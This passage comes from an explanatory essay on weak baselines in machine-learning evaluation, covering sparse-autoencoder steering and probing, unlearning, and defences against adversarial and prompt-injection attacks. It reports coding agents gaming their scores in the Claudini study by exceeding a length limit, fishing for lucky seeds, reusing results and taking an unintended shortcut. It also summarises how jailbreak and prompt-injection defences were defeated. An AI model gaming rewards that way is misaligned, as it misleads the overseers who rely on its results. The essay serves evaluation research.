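Critics of a method can also run it badly. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued that many features in AxBench were unsuitable for steering because they respond to a concept in the input but have little corresponding effect on the output. For example, one feature responded to the word "primary", but turning it up only made the model repeat "school".

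To find features that affect the output, they gave the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), amplified one feature, and checked whether the words associated with it became more likely. This takes one run of the model per feature and no labeled data. They then dropped features that scored below a threshold and repeated the AxBench steering test on the larger model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
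|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the best filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over the scores Wu and colleagues published. But their rerun without the filter also scored higher than those published results, perhaps because of different instructions or an inconsistent language-model judge. Compared with that rerun, the filter improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The published scores were a weak baseline for measuring the filter's effect, like the low starting scores in the dispute over reinforcement learning for mathematics.

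The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the test, while the averages for prompting and LoRA include all the concepts. Steering towards an excluded concept would require another method. Even with these advantages, the SAE closed only 35% to 40% of the published gap to prompting.

In a second reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the 50 best matches from each site, and steering with several sites' labels did about as well as the LoRA result in AxBench. This also held at a layer they had not used while developing the method.

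Prompting still did better, and it also improved with the new labels, possibly because they were simpler. The LoRA score came from a different set of concepts, so comparisons with it are only approximate. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That would matter for judging how well SAEs describe a model, but someone who just wants to control the model can use whichever method works.

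Researchers are still improving steering with SAEs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest statistical scores, as earlier work had done, doesn't give the best steering. The AxBench result for SAEs was therefore too low, but none of the published improvements covered here has made them steer better than a prompt.

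### Do SAE features make better probes?

SAEs might still help with classification when labels are scarce or unreliable. A probe trained on only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns than one trained on the full activation.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes with simpler baselines on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard classifiers on the raw activations, with ten hyperparameter settings for each.

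They asked whether SAEs would help someone who already had the baselines, rather than looking for the best SAE result. For each dataset, this person would pick the probe with the best validation score. With plenty of balanced data, the person would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score would be slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve results with scarce or unbalanced data either. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes had no advantage over logistic regression in a direct comparison.

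SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (0.99 on the scale AxBench uses for detection) but scored only 0.64 after translation into French, because it responded to the English words rather than the concept.

These results seemed to conflict with earlier work at Anthropic, where SAE probes slightly outperformed the baseline on one dataset. Those probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. So they tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets, and then also gave the baseline access to the whole text.

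| What the SAE probe uses | What the baseline uses | Datasets where the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value across the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last token and a learned weighting of the whole text | 8.7% |

The Anthropic team had also given its baseline the whole text, but did so by taking the highest value each number in the activation reached across the text. This works poorly because a single number in an activation usually has no meaning of its own. Treating both methods identically had weakened the baseline, just as giving different optimizers the same weight decay had weakened one of them.

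The SAE probes could improve with more work. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study that used all the features and found an advantage for SAE probes, although its baseline used only single tokens. They also compared eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024. The newer ones seemed slightly better for probing, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

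In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had put a lot of work into SAEs, described testing whether SAEs were useful for a practical safety task. The task was to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained probes on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training.

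An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new requests. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fit it and did well on similar requests, but did worse than the linear probe on the new ones, where the team had expected SAE probes to have an advantage. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The SAE lost information, which was part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score on the new requests dropped by 0.048, or by 0.039 with the chat-trained SAE.

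The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority because of several disappointing results, including the steering and probing studies above, but said that SAEs could still be useful for investigating strange model behavior. For example, the team used an SAE feature for question marks to discover that only the harmless requests in their own data included questions, so a probe could have separated the two groups by punctuation. They removed this and other differences before the main test, which made the test slightly unfair to SAEs because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

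### What the tests leave out

Marks, an interpretability researcher who had developed another use for SAEs, objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation. Marks argued that a category like "harmful" may depend on many concepts at once, so a probe that uses few features may not generalize better even if those features describe the model perfectly. If so, the experiment tested a belief about classification more than the quality of SAEs. The team replied that detecting harmful intent is an important task and that the size of the gap was still evidence against SAEs.

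Marks expects interpretability to be most useful when nobody has data that isolates the unwanted behavior. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions partly from their gender, and no gender labels are available. A person could read descriptions of the features the classifier relies on and switch off the ones about gender. A standard gender probe can't be trained without those labels. A commenter questioned whether such cases would arise in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into collecting the missing data.

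SAEs may also help researchers discover things they weren't looking for. Using SAE features, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that many labels in a well-known grammar dataset were wrong. They also noticed that in a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a period. They then showed that ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems, but by then they knew what to look for. A better test would give two teams the same faulty data, one with an SAE and one without, and see which finds more faults.

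### Comparing SAEs with random features

When researchers can't measure usefulness directly, they often score an SAE by how easy its features are to explain. One language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. These scores need a baseline too, and a natural choice is an SAE that can't have learned anything about how the model works.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. The features often scored about as well on ease of explanation as those from trained models, especially when the models were large. Scores fell to nearly chance when the researchers replaced each token of a trained model's input with fresh random noise, so the structure of the text probably explains the random models' scores.

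The features from random models, however, mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in the later layers. A feature that responds to one token is easy to describe, so it can get a high score without revealing much about the model.

Other measures did separate trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, found that SAEs from a trained model did much better on most tests that use labeled data, particularly probing. It also warned that probes work less well on random models to begin with, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

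In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and limited what the SAE could learn. In their main comparison, the limited SAEs scored very close to normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for ease of explanation, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts such as the country a city is in.

Most of this close match came from SAEs whose directions weren't completely random. Each direction started at random and could then turn by up to 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the starting point). Random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so a 37-degree turn leaves plenty of room for learning.

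With completely fixed random directions, an SAE explained 58% of the variation in the activations in one comparison, while a normal SAE explained 85%. The SAE with fixed directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing facts, compared with about 0.73 for a normal one. But on probing, both scored 0.70 in at least one setting. An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so some will match a concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. Its scores on editing facts and reconstructing activations are somewhat more informative.

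An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Unlearning and preference training

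Unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, such as how to make a biological weapon, usually by training it further (fine-tuning). In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker and colleagues (2024) instead tried telling the model not to reveal the material, or filtering its answers. On existing benchmarks, these baselines achieved results comparable to fine-tuning.

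This doesn't make a filter equivalent to unlearning, because the knowledge is still in the model, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. Thaker and colleagues concluded that the field needed tests that could distinguish the two. An agent rewarded on the existing tests could earn the reward just by writing a good prompt.

SAEs haven't clearly improved unlearning. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which suppressing SAE features removed knowledge about biological weapons less effectively than the baselines. In 2025, Smith and colleagues counted this among the negative results behind their decision, though they also mentioned more promising work on unlearning in image generators.

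Preference training uses people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers often train a reward model to predict these judgments, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher on the reward model. The standard algorithm was PPO, which limits the size of each update and trains an additional network to estimate the reward an unfinished answer will receive. REINFORCE, a much older method, uses the plain update described in the first section.

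In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) found that variants of REINFORCE outperformed PPO at preference training. They argued that PPO's added components solve a problem that matters less here, because the language model is already well trained before reinforcement learning begins. PPO is sensitive to its hyperparameters, so the size of the gap depends on how well they tuned it.

GRPO also omits PPO's additional network. The agents in Si and colleagues' study beat GRPO with an even simpler policy-gradient method, but only after tuning that method heavily, so the result doesn't show which algorithm is better when both are tuned equally.

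A more complex method did win clearly in Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiment on sycophancy. Plain supervised fine-tuning fell far short even after at least 150 attempts to tune it, so this is stronger evidence than most comparisons in this area.

### What this means for rewards

In several of these cases, researchers found the strongest simple baseline only after the complex method had already looked successful. Marks lists three examples. Searching the training data by meaning worked well for uncovering a model's hidden objective, a task where SAEs had done well. Linear probes could find misleading patterns in datasets. Deleting gendered words worked well on the profession task that Marks had used to demonstrate SAEs.

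Suppose a designer had built an environment from the 60 probing datasets before anyone tried the stronger baseline. If an agent earned a reward for each dataset where its SAE probe beat the last-token probe, it would have won on 19.6% of them. Against the stronger baseline it would have won on 8.7%, so more than half of the rewarded wins would have depended on the baseline being weak. If the reward had been the plain margin over the baseline, the weaker frozen baseline wouldn't have changed what the agent learned, but people reading its results would still have overestimated SAEs.

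The researchers found the stronger baseline because they looked for it, even though they had wanted SAEs to perform better. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising SAE results repeatedly misled them at first, then disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. An agent that chose its own baseline and was rewarded for the margin over it would have had a reason to stop at 19.6%.

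A designer can't expect to find every strong baseline in advance, but some are easy enough to include every time. For work on a model's internals, these are prompting, a linear probe that can use the whole text, and the same method with random features. If someone later finds a better baseline, the designer can run it in the same environment and rescore the saved results before using them to train another agent.

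A better baseline won't help if the score itself is wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six SAEBench tests. Two of them, which measure the effect of removing selected features, could give an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. An agent rewarded on those tests could learn to stop training SAEs early, whatever baseline the designer subtracted.

Some of the tests were also too noisy to distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design with three random seeds each, and on several tests each seed gave a different winner. The most reliable test was adapted from Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, but even it didn't reliably separate similar designs. Before using such a score as a reward, a designer can run it on copies of an SAE saved at different stages of training, and on the same design trained with several seeds. If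 the score falls as the SAE improves in other respects, or changes more between seeds than between designs, it isn't ready to be used for training an agent.

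## Does testing a defence against weak attacks repeat the weak-baseline problem?

Yes, and the errors are often larger than those from weak baselines. Researchers usually score a defence, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot, by how rarely attacks on it succeed. The people who build the defence often run the attacks too, and weak attacks make a defence look better than it is, just as a weak baseline does for a new method. In re-tests since 2018, many defences that had reportedly stopped nearly every attack stopped very few once other researchers used stronger attacks.

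### How a weaker attack raises the score

Suppose that someone builds a defence with effort *x* and attacks it with effort *y*, and write *A*(*x*, *y*) for the share of attacks that succeed. The score is 1 − *A*(*x*, *y*). If both efforts come out of one budget *B*, the score becomes

*R*(*x*) = 1 − *A*(*x*, *B* − *x*)

Moving effort from the attack to the defence tends to lower *A*, because it both strengthens the defence and weakens the attack. As with the margin reward, the score is highest when no effort goes to the other side, which here is the attack.

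In this invented example, each attempt gets past the old defence 5% of the time and the new one 2.5% of the time. The table shows the share of targets that survive every attempt.

| Attempts per target | Old defence | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 98% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% |
| 50 | 8% | 28% |

With 50 attack attempts, the new defence scores about 20 points higher than the old one. Cutting the attempts from 50 to 1 raises the old defence's score by 87 points. An agent that ran its own attacks would therefore gain over four times as much by stopping after one attempt as by halving the failure rate.

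This score also has a flaw that a margin doesn't have, because it gives full marks to a defence that blocks everything. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that stopping 95% of attacks is impractical if the defence also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, and that most published tests don't report how much legitimate behaviour is flagged. In tests reported in *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, a rival product became more cautious under attack. Fewer attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. A designer who uses this reward needs to measure useful work as well.

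### Image classifiers

The early evidence concerns adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The usual measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of images the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine defences from that year's ICLR conference. Seven had seemed strong because they disrupted the calculations that standard attack programs rely on. The researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two held up, and both used adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images.

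Other researchers responded by adding adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, to their tests. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test, up from a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless defeated all 13 recent defences they examined. They had picked the 13 for variety before seeing any results. The inventors of 12 agreed that the attacks worked, and the inventors of the other didn't reply.

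| Defence | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.2% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Thermometer encoding, which changes how the classifier represents colors, made the classifier less robust, although the weak attack had made it look like a large advance. In the same re-test, a classifier with adversarial training alone classified 47% of images correctly, 17 points more than one that used both.

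The inventors of almost all 13 defences had tried adaptive attacks, so they weren't careless. But many had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own. An inventor who stops looking for stronger attacks once one fails makes much the same mistake as a researcher who stops tuning a baseline once their own method beats it.

### Language models

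When researchers turned to language models, many went back to testing defences with fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They picked the most promising of several automated attacks for each defence and ran a public contest with more than 500 participants.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Against two defences meant to keep the model's attention on the user's instructions, the success rate rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter, did somewhat better, but 71% of attacks got through.

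People were the strongest attackers. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. With hundreds of contestants, the group had many chances to get lucky, but real attackers also get many chances and need only one success.

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also don't show how much computing power each attack needed, since Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on it. They acknowledge that a filter that fails against a determined expert can still stop casual misuse. But the original success rates were useless as estimates of what a capable attacker could do. The survey of agent security found in April 2026 that most tests still used a fixed attack.

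### Unlearning and open models

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so a safeguard built into the weights has to survive more training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how Łucki and colleagues re-tested RMU, a method meant to remove hazardous knowledge. A tiny amount of training on unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. Łucki and colleagues concluded that existing unlearning methods mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

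*Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several methods. After unlearning, most models correctly answered fewer than 40% of the questions on the forbidden material, compared with 35% for guessing. After further training on similar material, their scores rose back to about 50%. The paper's own method stayed below 40%. Researchers who propose a defence have good reason to attack its rivals hard, so the results for the rivals are more convincing than the result for the new method, which outside researchers still need to attack.

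*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that further training on related material undid more of the unlearning than further training on unrelated material. A team that tested only with unrelated material would overrate its method.

Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist this kind of tampering. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents its method as the first to be robust under the attacks it considers. That claim does not cover other attacks. According to *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025), such methods also greatly reduce efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks. By 2026 there were dozens of proposals but no systematic way to compare them. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by running the same nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, some with added defences.

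### A fixed set of attacks

A standard set of attacks prevents the inventor of a defence from choosing weak attacks to test it, just as a frozen baseline prevents the inventor of a new method from choosing a weak baseline. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with fixed settings into a program called AutoAttack and ran it on 49 image classifiers from recent papers.

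It found lower robust accuracy than the inventors had reported for 48 of the 49. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. The inventors of the one exception had attacked their own model unusually hard, restarting the attack 180 times. The ranking also changed, with one classifier falling from 68.7% to 36.5%, below a standard adversarially trained model from 2018 (44.0%).

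*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking built around AutoAttack. The organizers run the attacks themselves and exclude types of classifier that standard attacks measure badly, such as those with random components. They also invite outsiders to attack the entries, and they publish any lower score beside the standard one. One entry had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack then reduced it to 7.4%.

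Unlike a frozen baseline's score, which the agent can't affect, a fixed attack's success rate depends on the defence. The agent can therefore raise its reward by building a defence that stops those particular attacks but remains vulnerable to others.

Human researchers have produced defences like this, probably unintentionally. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, examined a classifier that classified 62% of images correctly under AutoAttack but only 11% under an adaptive attack. RobustBench's rules would have excluded it because it relied on random changes to the image.

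A defence could also learn to recognize the attack program. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple detectors could spot nearly all of AutoAttack's images at its usual settings. The paper concludes that the attack is unrealistic, but the finding also points to a risk in using AutoAttack as a reward, because a defence that detects its images may not detect those made by other attacks. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested was reported to detect 71.4% of attacks, but it detected none of their adaptive ones.

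Athalye and colleagues described five symptoms of defences that merely disrupt attack programs. Other researchers then began treating the absence of these symptoms as proof of real robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, showed that the list doesn't cover every such defence.

Chen and colleagues based their jailbreak score on only three fixed types of attack, so the agents in their study may have overfitted to those attacks.

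### Can AI agents be the attackers?

An independent attacker plays the same role as the independent tuner in the two-party scheme, and its reward would be the attack success rate. Unlike the tuner, the attacker should know everything about the other side's work, which here is the defence. Against a defence called MELON, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

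Expert attackers are scarce, so it would help if AI agents could do this work. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break 75 defences for image classifiers. Of these, 51 came from published research code and 24 from a course, where the code was much cleaner. An agent succeeded if it cut a classifier's accuracy to less than half.

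Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code, defeating 11 of the 51 defences, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, defeating 18 of 24. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences running in the form it needed, and no model defeated any of the 16 that used an outdated software library. These scores date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

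*Claudini* (2026) provides newer evidence from a related task, in which coding agents received more than 30 published programs for attacking language models and had to write better ones within a fixed computing budget. They had full access to the models they attacked during development.

| Target | Best earlier program | Best program by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety filter, 40 new requests | 48% | 80% |
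| Meta-SecAlign, 50 new tasks | 82% | 100% |

The agents had used other models to develop the programs that won on Meta-SecAlign, so they hadn't simply found a quirk of Meta-SecAlign. Most of their progress came from combining and tuning existing methods. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one earlier program, it did far worse.

Attack research has weak baselines too. *Claudini* measures an attack's error, meaning how far it is from its goal. The strongest earlier program had an error of 4.02 on new targets with its default settings and 2.45 after an ordinary hyperparameter search. Claude's best program reached 0.26. Comparing it only with the default settings would have exaggerated the improvement, since tuning the earlier program closes about 42% of the gap between 4.02 and 0.26.

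The agents also cheated. When Claude ran out of real improvements in one experiment, it exceeded a length limit, searched for lucky random seeds and reused earlier results. Its development score improved, but the gains didn't carry over to new targets. GPT-5.5 found an unintended shortcut within eight attempts, and the researchers had to tell it to stop. Attacking agents therefore need an independent scorer as much as defending agents do.

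*Claudini* proposes that surviving such agents should be the minimum test for any new defence. That is sensible, but an automated attack can be strong in one setting and weak in another. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts prompt-injection attacks automatically. Five defences had stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks on an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks regained some success against four of them. The *APEX* team tried the same tool with a different model, found that it barely improved on the fixed attacks, and left it out of their reported results. They disclose this and don't claim that the finding applies more widely. Still, a designer who wants a reliable reward shouldn't let a defence's inventors decide which attacks count.

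### What a failed attack can prove

Researchers can estimate a baseline's best score for a given budget from its tuning curve. A flat curve is much weaker evidence about a defence, because someone may still think of a different kind of attack.

Even for one kind of attack, failed attempts are weak evidence that a defence works. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. The success rate per attempt could still be as high as 1%, since a rate of 1% would produce 300 straight failures about 5% of the time. At a 1% success rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The calculation also assumes that future attackers will attack in much the same way as the tester.

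Researchers can at least check that an attack is strong enough to find weaknesses they know are there. Zhang and colleagues altered the defended classifier so that every image was certain to have a successful attack nearby, then ran the defence's original test on the altered classifier. The test found the weakness for only 60% of the images, so it was too weak to support the original claim. Designers could run a similar check before using any attack as part of a reward.

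A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, provided it follows the rules. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' re-test had a bug that let the attack change images by up to ten times the limit. One of the defence's inventors found the bug. The corrected attack still defeated the defence, and Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

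For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no attack within the limit will succeed on a certain share of images. That share is a minimum for robust accuracy, and the accuracy under the best known attack is a maximum. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the minimum is often far too low to be informative. But for one classifier of handwritten digits, the proven minimum was 93.32% and the accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so no future attack within the limit can lower its score by more than 0.64 points.
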